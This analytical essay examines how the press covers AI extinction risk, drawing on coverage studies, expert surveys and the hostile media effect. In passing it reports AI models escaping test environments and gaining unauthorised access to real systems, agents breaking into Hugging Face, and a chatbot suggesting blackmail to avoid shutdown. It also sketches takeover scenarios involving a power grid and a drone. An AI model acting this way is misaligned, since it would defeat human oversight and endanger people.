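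The writer at Talking Points Memo tried to avoid both mistakes. Left-leaning critics of AI had reflexively said that the companies were just trying to scare people, which the writer thought might be true but was too comfortable an answer. But the risk estimates that AI company employees were swapping, some under 10% and some over 50%, reminded the writer of a late-night dorm argument. The writer also compared them to venture capital, in which investors back ten implausible plans because one might succeed.

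The article proposes starting with smaller disasters, such as a rogue AI system seizing the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone out. Readers can picture that, consider how likely it is and ask whether companies are building something faster than they can learn to control it. This is a sensible way to explain the subject. But the article also calls extinction a "wildly unhelpful prism" even if the risk is very real, which goes too far. Governments deciding whether to ban superintelligence need to know whether the largest risk is real, and they can't learn that from the example of a grid failure.

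Reporters who did use the numbers sometimes got them wrong. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was worth paying into a pension given a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, a forecast it credited to an Anthropic "whistleblower". The columnist had combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over his ten years, the chance of extinction by the summer of 2030 would be about 4%. He may not think the risk is spread evenly, but his statement alone does not support the headline.

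The column then became more careful, quoting Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction. She said that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely because "we are clueless". She still thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a forecast. She also said that many of the people making decisions about AI are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. Coxon had said nearly the same in his resignation post.

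Safety researchers had different grievances. Hubinger, who is one of them, had himself offered the number that Véliz and others objected to. Coxon objected when the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". He told *Time* that the label was "kind of insane", because the heads of the companies say the same things in public. Gizmodo reported his objection under the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Alexander was much angrier in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, but he was writing about Pinker's social media posts, not the news.

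### Four news reports and a podcast

Both complaints could be right if reporters repeated or mocked Coxon's conclusion without discussing his reasons. Four reports from the first days after his post give some idea of whether this happened, but they were hand-picked and can't represent a month of coverage.

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) began with Coxon's concerns and placed them among earlier warnings, from inside and outside the industry, that AI might elude human control. It also reported his charge that the companies were preoccupied with beating each other, which is the pressure of rivalry in step 2 of Carlsmith's argument. The report was accurate and calm, and neither endorsed nor mocked the warning.

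Axios led with the shares that Coxon gave up. Readers needed to know this because many suspected a marketing stunt, and it makes his sincerity more likely. The report is less help in judging his claim about extinction, since the shares have no bearing on how likely extinction is.

The news report in Fortune (2026) did the most to help readers judge the claim. It set Coxon's words beside announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, made about a week apart that summer, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Readers could see why someone might doubt that developers can control their models, and also that nobody had died. A separate commentary in Fortune (2026) was more critical, praising Coxon for giving up his shares but objecting that he had left the most essential question unanswered.

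Gizmodo was the rudest of the four. Its writer called Coxon a "Doomlord" and recommended reading his most famous sentence by a campfire with a torch held under the chin. But the same short article explained that the crux of his message was subtler, and gave one of his reasons, that the race between companies could produce AI that nobody could control. It also noted that many people had said similar things before.

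The idea that reporters skipped the argument is therefore too simple for these four reports. They conveyed the conclusion and something about the rivalry between companies, and Fortune's included evidence about control. An opinion column from the same month, TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, fits the idea much better. It lists earlier scares, including genetically modified "Frankenfoods" and self-replicating nanomachines, and complains that the scarier a name is, the less anyone checks the maths behind it, but it doesn't check any maths itself.

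The column does mention a study that partly supports the complaint that the press is too credulous. George Gaskell of the London School of Economics found in 1999 that public fear followed the amount of media coverage rather than the size of the risk. If that is also true of AI, even a careful report like PBS's adds to public alarm by adding to the coverage.

Coxon had the most trouble with the last step, in which people fail to take control back. On *The Daily*, Natalie Kitroeff asked him exactly how AI could extinguish humanity. He admitted that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question". He suggested that, as more devices go online, a future version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could hack into a military drone and fly it around killing people.

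Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, was struck by how hard Coxon found this. Marcus had recently proposed that people worry less about "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction, and more about "P(dystopia)", the probability that governments use AI surveillance to stay in power. Zuckerman found it much easier to describe a dystopia in detail. In his version, reliable news disappears behind paywalls, chatbots learn from free propaganda, and the companies that control information cooperate with whoever controls the government.

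Coxon's difficulty doesn't refute him, because somebody who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas people start with all the armies, power stations and laboratories. Coxon needed to explain how an AI system would gain control of enough of them, and one hacked drone is a poor explanation. He would have done better to say how a system might persuade people to help it.

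## What do studies of coverage and surveys of experts show?

The critics of the Coxon coverage and most of the people complaining about dismissal each relied on a handful of articles. Showing that the press as a whole is biased requires a larger sample. It also requires a standard for unbiased coverage, because "too little" and "too frightening" are comparisons.

Researchers could count how much of the coverage goes to catastrophic risk, judge how alarming its tone is, or compare it with what experts believe. Nobody knows the right amount of coverage, because it depends on the size of the risk, which is in dispute. Someone who reads Carlsmith's 5% as the chance that everybody dies can multiply it by eight billion people, get 400 million expected deaths, and conclude that most articles on AI harms should be about extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million gets 8,000 expected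 deaths and may think an occasional column is enough. Tone has the same problem, since a frightening article is misleading only if the danger is small. Comparing coverage with expert opinion seems to avoid this problem, provided that somebody has asked the right experts a clear question.

### How much coverage the risk gets

The most useful count of AI harms in the news is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched a database of world news for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 of them from 27 countries. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised every harm they mentioned, which left 16,312 articles with at least one harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, with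 almost perfect agreement, and the model sorted the rest.

Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms, or about 1,180 articles. The category included the end of the human race, loss of control leading to war, and AI systems that act against human interests. Half of the articles mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 1.86% mentioned environmental damage. Allaham and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a small but not insignificant part of the coverage, and that the press is more concerned with harms that are already happening.

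The 7% figure depends on which articles are counted and how risks are grouped. About 62% of the articles the researchers downloaded reported no harm, so existential risk came up in fewer than 3% of all the articles about AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered 12,385 articles from six countries and used a different list of risks. The category that included extinction accounted for 20% of the American articles, but it also included ordinary failures, such as chatbot guardrails that break easily, so the 20% is not the share of articles about extinction.

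In the 27-country study, GPT-4o sorted summaries only moderately well, putting about 15% of the hand-sorted ones into a plainly wrong category. The effect on the published share of existential-risk mentions is smaller, because missed mentions and wrongly included ones can partly cancel out. If, for illustration, GPT-4o caught 70% of the true mentions and 65% of those it flagged were real, the true share would be about 6.7%, close to the published one.

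A bigger problem is that the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Many of the newspapers that safety researchers complain about charge their readers, so the sample probably underrepresents them.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. The highest figure, 23.1%, is for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but they supplied very few articles, and the percentage would fit three articles out of thirteen. In the six-country study, left-leaning American outlets tended to report that AI systems are unreliable, while right-leaning ones tended to report that they might become capable of mass harm. Readers of the left-leaning outlets would therefore see more about the weaknesses of current systems, which sceptics cite against step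 1 of Carlsmith's argument, than about what might happen if developers overcame them.

Counting mentions also doesn't distinguish an article that gives the subject one sentence from one that gives it two thousand words. Andrea Horváthová searched British newspapers for her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025). Her search ran from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out. She found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers, and most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

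She then analysed five articles closely. The *Daily Mail* asked whether AI could destroy humanity, quoted Elon Musk and other famous names, and described the paperclip maximiser. The *Independent* reported the extinction statement in 439 words. The *Guardian* printed an opinion piece by Stephen Marche, who called the talk of extinction "silly" and a kind of advertising. Marche later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the *New York Times*. In the *Times*, two Oxford professors proposed six ways to contain AI. A Scottish newspaper briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before turning to disinformation and Scotland's life sciences industry.

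Horváthová concluded that all five gave little space to how the catastrophe might happen. They tended to quote someone influential on the danger and then move on to another subject, related or not. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the safety researchers' complaint, and it comes from someone who does not share their worries. She says that she is left-wing, sceptical of corporate power and opposed to the focus on distant outcomes of AI, and that the newspapers' interest in the apocalypse led her to the subject.

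She complains that the *Independent* article repeated the warnings of industry leaders without questioning their intentions. A safety researcher could complain that the same article gave no reason for the warnings. Both would be objecting that it quoted the warnings without explaining them, so thin reporting can look credulous to one reader and dismissive to another. But five articles are too few to show how common this is, and one person chose and interpreted them all. Her definition of existential risk was also broad enough to include autonomous weapons.

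### How alarming it sounds

Studies of tone give mixed results, partly because they cover different periods. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and focused on its economic side. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year before the generative AI boom. They found a cautious tone and more interest in current uses than in speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

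Headlines were darker after ChatGPT came out. Horváthová cites an analysis by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%. These headlines were not necessarily about extinction, however, and those months included Hinton's resignation and the open letter calling for a pause. A University of Nottingham blog post also describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub says that AI could kill humans within two years, but at least we can stop worrying about climate change.

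*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, in which comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons and climate change were common. The extinction statement itself made the nuclear comparison, so a reporter who repeats it may only be reporting what the statement said.

Measures of tone can also penalise accurate coverage. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), two researchers at the University of Málaga built an index of "AI anxiety" and applied it to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers. They were looking for coverage that portrays AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. This is a reasonable way to find exaggerated stories about ChatGPT, but an accurate headline about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would also have to make AI sound autonomous.

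### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, offers a way to sort opinions about AI without a single scale from positive to negative. The letters stand for valence (how good or bad somebody thinks AI is), effectiveness (how well they think it works) and trajectory (how fast they expect it to improve, spread and change society). She uses the three to define four narratives that she considers common in the United States:

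| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | High | Fast | Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Very negative | High | Fast | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very negative | Low | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" |

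The scheme explains why people who dislike AI companies often can't agree. Bender and Yudkowsky both think the companies are doing harm, but Bender thinks the products don't work and Yudkowsky thinks they will work too well. Morris also notices that many deniers argue both that AI is useless and that it will spread fast enough to do great damage. These claims don't necessarily contradict each other, because managers can buy a bad product and dismiss staff anyway.

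Morris argues that all four narratives exaggerate something. She expects calm accounts to get less attention because the media amplify extreme and negative ones. Her example is the 2023 extinction statement. Some signatories may only have wanted to tell politicians that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. She did not collect a sample of articles, so her scheme can't show which narrative is most common or whether reporters prefer one.

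The scheme also sorts people by their conclusions and ignores their reasons. Marcus is one of her examples of denial because he doubts that today's methods will ever lead to human-like intelligence. A reporter who relied on the label would miss that he also wants much more work on AI safety. Morris's treatment of doom has a similar weakness. She summarises Yudkowsky's argument in a sentence and warns that such narratives may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but she doesn't say which step of the argument makes the probability so low.

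### What AI researchers believe

In January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from a survey by AI Impacts, where Katja Grace is the lead researcher and which had surveyed the field twice before. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had presented or published work in prominent AI conferences and journals, and that 2,778 of them, about one in seven, replied. Half of the respondents estimated at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

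The headlines simplified this in two ways. The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the 5% is not purely a chance of death. Half the respondents gave 5% or more, but the other half gave less, some perhaps close to zero, so the survey does not show that researchers agree on 5%.

Several researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the doomers' point of view. Some questions asked respondents to assume that developers would eventually build a machine able to outperform a person at every possible task. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. Somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a machine, and a 10% chance that it would lead to disaster if built, puts the overall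 risk at 5%, but a headline writer might well print the 10%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Pinker and Ball make similar complaints about the public debate. Respondents also didn't have to give their reasons, and Dietterich doubts that most of them did a careful analysis. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers are worried, but much weaker evidence that their worry is justified.

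Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. She also pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The share of invitees who would have given a figure of 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7%, if everyone who failed to reply would have answered below 5%, to 93%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the true share.

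Grace's critics also objected that AI Impacts has received funding from effective altruist organisations. She answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions carefully. Dietterich had read them, so his objection is more useful than the general one about effective altruism.

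About 1,400 published AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or higher, even on the most sceptical reading. That refutes a journalist's claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support a headline saying that scientists in general expect one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain the split by surveying AI experts on the central concepts of AI safety. The survey found that many of them know little about these concepts, and that those who know least are also the least concerned. This fits Krueger's experience of colleagues who dismissed arguments they hadn't read. A safety researcher could cite the survey as evidence that sceptical experts are often uninformed.

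But concern could instead lead people to learn the arguments. People who are already worried have a reason to study the subject, and people who find the first few pages unconvincing stop reading. Similarly, people who know the most about astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in it. Showing that knowledge causes concern would require teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of AI researchers and comparing the two halves afterwards.

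The wording of a question can also create an apparent disagreement between experts. Imagine 1,000 researchers who all think there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction and a 60% chance that it floods elections with lies. In a survey on the probability of extinction, they would answer 5%. If a second survey included an open question about what worries them most, a large majority might well name the lies. Safety researchers could then quote the 5% to argue that newspapers neglect the danger, and critics could quote the other answers to argue that newspapers exaggerate it. An open question is better for learning what people think about unprompted, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

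Expert opinion doesn't provide a simple benchmark for how much coverage the risk should get. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but a probability can't determine whether 7% of articles on AI harms is the right share. Reporters can still describe expert opinion accurately by saying that many AI researchers see a real risk of catastrophe, many do not, and the surveys can't establish the proportions.

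### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics would say that even 7% is too much. Lennard (2026) made the case in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned. Altman, Amodei and Musk had just called for AI development to slow down. Lennard thought it suspicious that they did so when people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

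In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public debates risk, criticises the editorial as an attempt to push the question of catastrophic risk aside. It also describes a *Washington Post* article from the following week as dismissive, because the article called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

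Lennard makes two claims. The first is that the talk suits the executives, which may be true whatever effect it has. She notes that AI stocks had recently fallen amid the warnings, so it doesn't suit them in every way. The second is that the talk makes people pay less attention to present harms, and researchers can test this.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In a University of Zurich account of the research, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce "alertness to present problems". Morris, who thinks doom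 narratives do harm in other ways, accepts that they seem to raise fears of extinction without lowering concern about other AI risks.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim. With so many participants, a large drop in concern would probably have shown up. But Lennard and the editors of *Nature* were also worried about what politicians and journalists do, and a politician can use a scary speech to avoid a vote on data centres even if voters care about them as much as ever. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs greatly from following weeks of coverage.

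The events of 2023 provide a rougher test of whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms, because such warnings suddenly became common that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for algorithmic bias also increased. But three of the four sessions on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and searches about copyright tended to be lower when searches about existential risk were higher.

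This evidence doesn't prove much, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI, and foundations may take months to change their priorities. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the warnings drove present harms off the agenda. The counts by Allaham and colleagues suggest the same. Their percentages add up to more than 100 because many articles mention several kinds of harm, so an article can discuss extinction without leaving out discrimination.

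Their data give some support to Lennard's concern about data centres. Articles were about four times as likely to mention existential risk as environmental damage. But if distraction were the cause of this gap, it is odd that discrimination and job losses got so much more attention than extinction. The data also end in October 2024, well before American polls found majority opposition to data centres.

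### Whether articles explain the argument

Safety researchers mainly complain that journalists don't engage with their reasons for concern, and none of these studies counted how often articles give those reasons. Neither a study of headlines nor a model that sorts summaries of harms can measure this. An article that calls extinction a marketing ploy and one that goes through Carlsmith's argument premise by premise could both count as mentions of existential risk. Horváthová came closest, but covered only five articles. A comparison of nine reviews of one book doesn't show what news coverage does, because reviewers have to discuss a book's argument and reporters often don't.

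A proper study would not be difficult. Two people could independently read a random 400 of the roughly 1,180 articles in the existential category and record whether each gives any reason why an AI system might turn against people or escape their control, and whether any sceptic it quotes names a faulty step in the argument for that risk. The resulting percentages would be within about five points of the true ones. The readers could also check whether reporters asked sceptics and worried people for evidence equally often, which would help test the opposite complaint, that the press is too credulous.

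Readers would need to compare this coverage with coverage of another danger, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose one in five articles about AI extinction gave the argument for it. If one in five articles about engineered pandemics also explained how a pandemic could start, the fault would lie with short news stories in general. If three in five did, safety researchers would have strong evidence that reporters treat their warnings differently. Readers would also need newer articles, since the sample ends almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

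## Are the complainants oversensitive advocates?

Until somebody does such a study, much of the evidence that the press is unfair consists of people saying so. These complaints are less reliable because people with strong opinions tend to find coverage hostile whichever side they are on, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect suggests a simple explanation of the whole dispute, that safety researchers are advocates who can't bear ordinary scrutiny.

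### Two groups watch the same news

In September 1982 militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, just after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) tested how 144 Stanford students reacted to television news about the massacre. Of these, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. They all watched the same six network reports, 36 minutes in total, and rated them from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

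The pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the news favoured the other side. The pro-Israeli students also thought 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students put the figures at 42% and 26%. Each group expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

The two groups still disagreed about how fair the reports were after the researchers controlled for these different perceptions. Someone who is sure that one side is to blame will think a balanced report is unfair even if they describe its contents accurately.

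The students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias. Vallone and colleagues suggest that these students could think of more facts that the reports had left out. Safety researchers may be similar, since they know the argument for catastrophe well and notice when it is missing. But the students rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know the most also tended to care the most, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of strong feelings.

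People do not always see the media as hostile. In a telephone survey just before the 1980 American presidential election, the same researchers found that two-thirds of 160 voters thought the media had been fair. Among those who did see bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, Carter and Reagan supporters who rated particular articles showed no general tendency to see them as hostile, apparently because few still cared much.

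Later experiments support the main finding. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer (2020) combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average difference of 0.67 standard deviations between opposing groups. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, this means that a randomly chosen supporter of a cause will rate the same report as less friendly to it than a randomly chosen opponent does about 68% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Krismer found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies. An earlier meta-analysis had also found a moderate effect, but Krismer criticised its statistics and its mixture of methods.

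None of this research shows who is right about a particular article. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness, and wrote that the media "presumably are sometimes guilty as charged". The neutral students' average rating was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli group's, but the researchers warned that this didn't settle who was right, because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel without noticing. Krismer also included studies of reports that really were slanted, where both sides may see the same slant but disagree about how strong it is.

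The effect therefore predicts complaints whether or not the coverage is fair. Suppose, with invented figures, that committed readers complain about 90% of unfair articles and 60% of fair ones. If someone thought an article had a 50% chance of being unfair, hearing a complaint should raise their estimate only to 60%. A complaint that points to a mistake readers can check for themselves is much better evidence.

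Cade Metz's 2025 article on the rationalists' conference centre drew opposite complaints. Rationalists thought it was hostile, while the writer at SFist thought it was too kind. These complaints don't show that the article was fair, because each side had a point: Metz had left out the reasons for fearing AI and the violent group that came out of the rationalist scene.

### Complaints about small things

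Oversensitivity is a stronger charge than the hostile media effect, which anyone with a cause can experience. An oversensitive advocate would object to any critical or personal detail, however accurate, and would keep quiet about errors that helped the cause.

Slate Star Codex readers campaigned against a *Times* article before it was published, and Scott Aaronson objected to the words "astoundingly verbose" when the article came out. Both reactions give some support to the first prediction. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, has noticed the same habit in people around her. In *talking to journalists*, she writes that what seems to her an accurate summary may seem to others like "making me look weird". Some people she knows thought a *New Yorker* article would have been better if it had left out personal anecdotes and been about a technical paper.

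Grace's own experience is very different. That magazine called her "an oversharer" and described her chaotic preparations for a dinner party, and she considers the coverage accurate and agreeable. She has talked to "maybe hundreds" of journalists and remembers about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly, which is about 1% if "hundreds" means 200. She isn't sure her relaxed approach would work for other people, and one of her readers suggested that it suits her because she has nothing to hide. Her record counts against the idea that reporters usually set out to mock people who worry about AI.

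Many rationalists expect that. A journalist who covers AI complained in *How to Talk to Journalists* that LessWrong's usual answer to that question seems to be "Don't". The post quotes the writer Nathan Young, who deals with reporters "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". In the LessWrong thread *Some ideas for interacting with reporters*, a user with experience of reporters in three countries said that "half the story is completely made up" and the rest twisted. That can't be true of reporting in general. Another user pointed out that nobody gains anything by telling journalists their profession is untrustworthy.

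The best-known version of the advice is more careful. When JKM asked the Effective Altruism Forum how to respond to a reporter's message, one person answered that "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters", but made an exception for reporters whose coverage of subjects you know well has been accurate and fair, which is a sensible test. The same person offers to answer reporters' questions off the record, and took it as a bad sign that only one, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had accepted. *How to Talk to Journalists* gives the more ordinary explanation that reporters can't directly use anything from such a conversation and may think it a waste of time.

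Refusing interviews is also weak evidence of oversensitivity, because it can make sense even if most reporters are fair. A student group organiser has little to gain from appearing in a newspaper and could lose a lot from one bad quotation. The Centre for Effective Altruism told its group organisers to decline politely for a few weeks while it had no capacity to train them, as a cautious press office might. But refusals make the coverage worse. A commenter under Young's post, *Advice for journalists*, wrote that a reporter who can't get one expert will usually find another. If the people who understand the argument for AI risk won't explain it, they have less right to complain when an article leaves it out.

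### What they accept

In September 2025, the *New York Times*, which had angered the rationalists more than any other newspaper, published Kevin Roose's profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the rationalists were hypersensitive, they should have hated it. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing reactions to Yudkowsky's book in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, called the profile a basic recitation of mostly accurate facts. He agreed with the economist Robin Hanson that it could have been more interesting, but thought that "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith" was great by the standards of *Times* profiles.

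He had set a low standard and was only one reader, but his reaction shows that at least one prominent complainant wasn't hostile to everything the newspaper printed. He also didn't need the profile to argue Yudkowsky's case, since a recitation of facts doesn't do that. Zack Davis, who had written critically about the movement, objected to Metz's religious vocabulary but told him "I'm definitely not demanding a puff piece".

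The community also publishes harsh criticism of itself. Clara Collier, a rationalist, wrote a long attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Mowshowitz's round-up listed negative reviews next to friendly ones. He recommended the book while saying that Yudkowsky and Soares might well be very wrong about central things, and he accepted that its style was not for everyone.

The tolerance had limits. The pseudonymous writer Janus said that people who call Yudkowsky "obviously wrong" are probably not very smart. Mowshowitz offered what he considered a kinder explanation, that such people were choosing not to think well or weren't trying to describe reality. Neither allowed that an intelligent person might have thought honestly about the argument and found an obvious mistake. Safety researchers complain when journalists explain their beliefs by psychology, but these two people on their side explained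 their critics' views the same way.

The most telling sign of oversensitivity would be complainants staying silent about errors in their favour. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody records the corrections people failed to request. In three online experiments, *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* found that people saw less bias in opinionated programmes they agreed with than neutral viewers saw in the same programmes. It would be surprising if safety researchers did not share this tendency.

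Some of their allies do not mind a frightening exaggeration. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* story from April 2026, describes a meeting in Berkeley where online creators learned how to cover AI risk. Drew Spartz, who makes videos on the subject, gave them a lesson in framing. He told them about a video that had flopped, on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, relying on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Rationalists would have been furious if a newspaper had used the same trick to make Yudkowsky look dangerous.

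There are counterexamples, such as Scott Alexander's rejection of his own supporters' conspiracy theories about the *Times*, although he came to believe something similar within weeks. The complainants seem to be ordinary partisans with an unusual habit of arguing among themselves in public, which catches only some of their side's errors.

### Press attention as a strategy

People who worry about AI want the press to report accurately, but they also want it to help get governments and companies to act. *Why Talk to Journalists*, a companion post to *How to Talk to Journalists* by the same journalist, argues that the media can steer companies, politicians and the public towards the decisions that safety people favour. The post calls it "pretty easy to steer articles" and gives the example of a CNN report about a suicide linked to ChatGPT, in which one anonymous former OpenAI employee connected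 the death to the race between AI companies.

The post treats some misquotation as acceptable in exchange for influence. It also says that misquotation is rarer than people expect and that the community has "over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident". This opinion is useful because the author knows both the newsrooms and the complainants. One reader found the post unsettling and called its outlook Machiavellian. The author partly agreed, blaming journalists' cynicism and rationalists' suspicion of journalists.

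A quotation that connects two subjects isn't dishonest if the connection is real. But this advice should make reporters careful, since the source may have prepared the quotation before the interview. Critics such as Philip Ball, who say the press is too credulous about AI catastrophe, can reasonably cite the advice.

Other groups pay for attention directly. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. According to the Inquirer, the videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had paid for 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which ran the Berkeley event, required its creators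 to devote 60% of their content for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as extinction.

Paid creators did not always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the *Post* that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". But somebody still paid to put the subject in front of viewers, and the groups that pay for such videos can't easily present themselves as neutral judges of bias in the news.

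Their opponents are advocates too, and some have more money. The same story reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call safety advocates "doomers" who impede American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The *Post* also disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

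### Who pays for journalism about AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and gives grants for articles. Hashim worked there when he complained that journalists scoffed at AGI. In October 2026 the centre announced that it would spend at least $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and media ventures (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the centre as close to the AI safety movement.

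Its first grant under the programme was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast for the American public broadcaster NPR presented by Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR will get another $250,000. A year after Roose wrote the profile of Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz praised, a funder with ties to the same movement supported his new podcast. The grant can't have paid for the profile, but it suggests that Roose's way of covering AI appeals to safety funders, which makes Mowshowitz's praise weaker evidence of tolerance than praise for a hostile reporter would be.

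The funding had already caused a dispute. In December 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that OpenAI had complained about an NBC News story from that October. As quoted in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025), OpenAI had told NBC privately that Tarbell had paid the story's author through a fellowship, and that Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. The institute therefore funds campaigning videos and also helps to fund news reporting.

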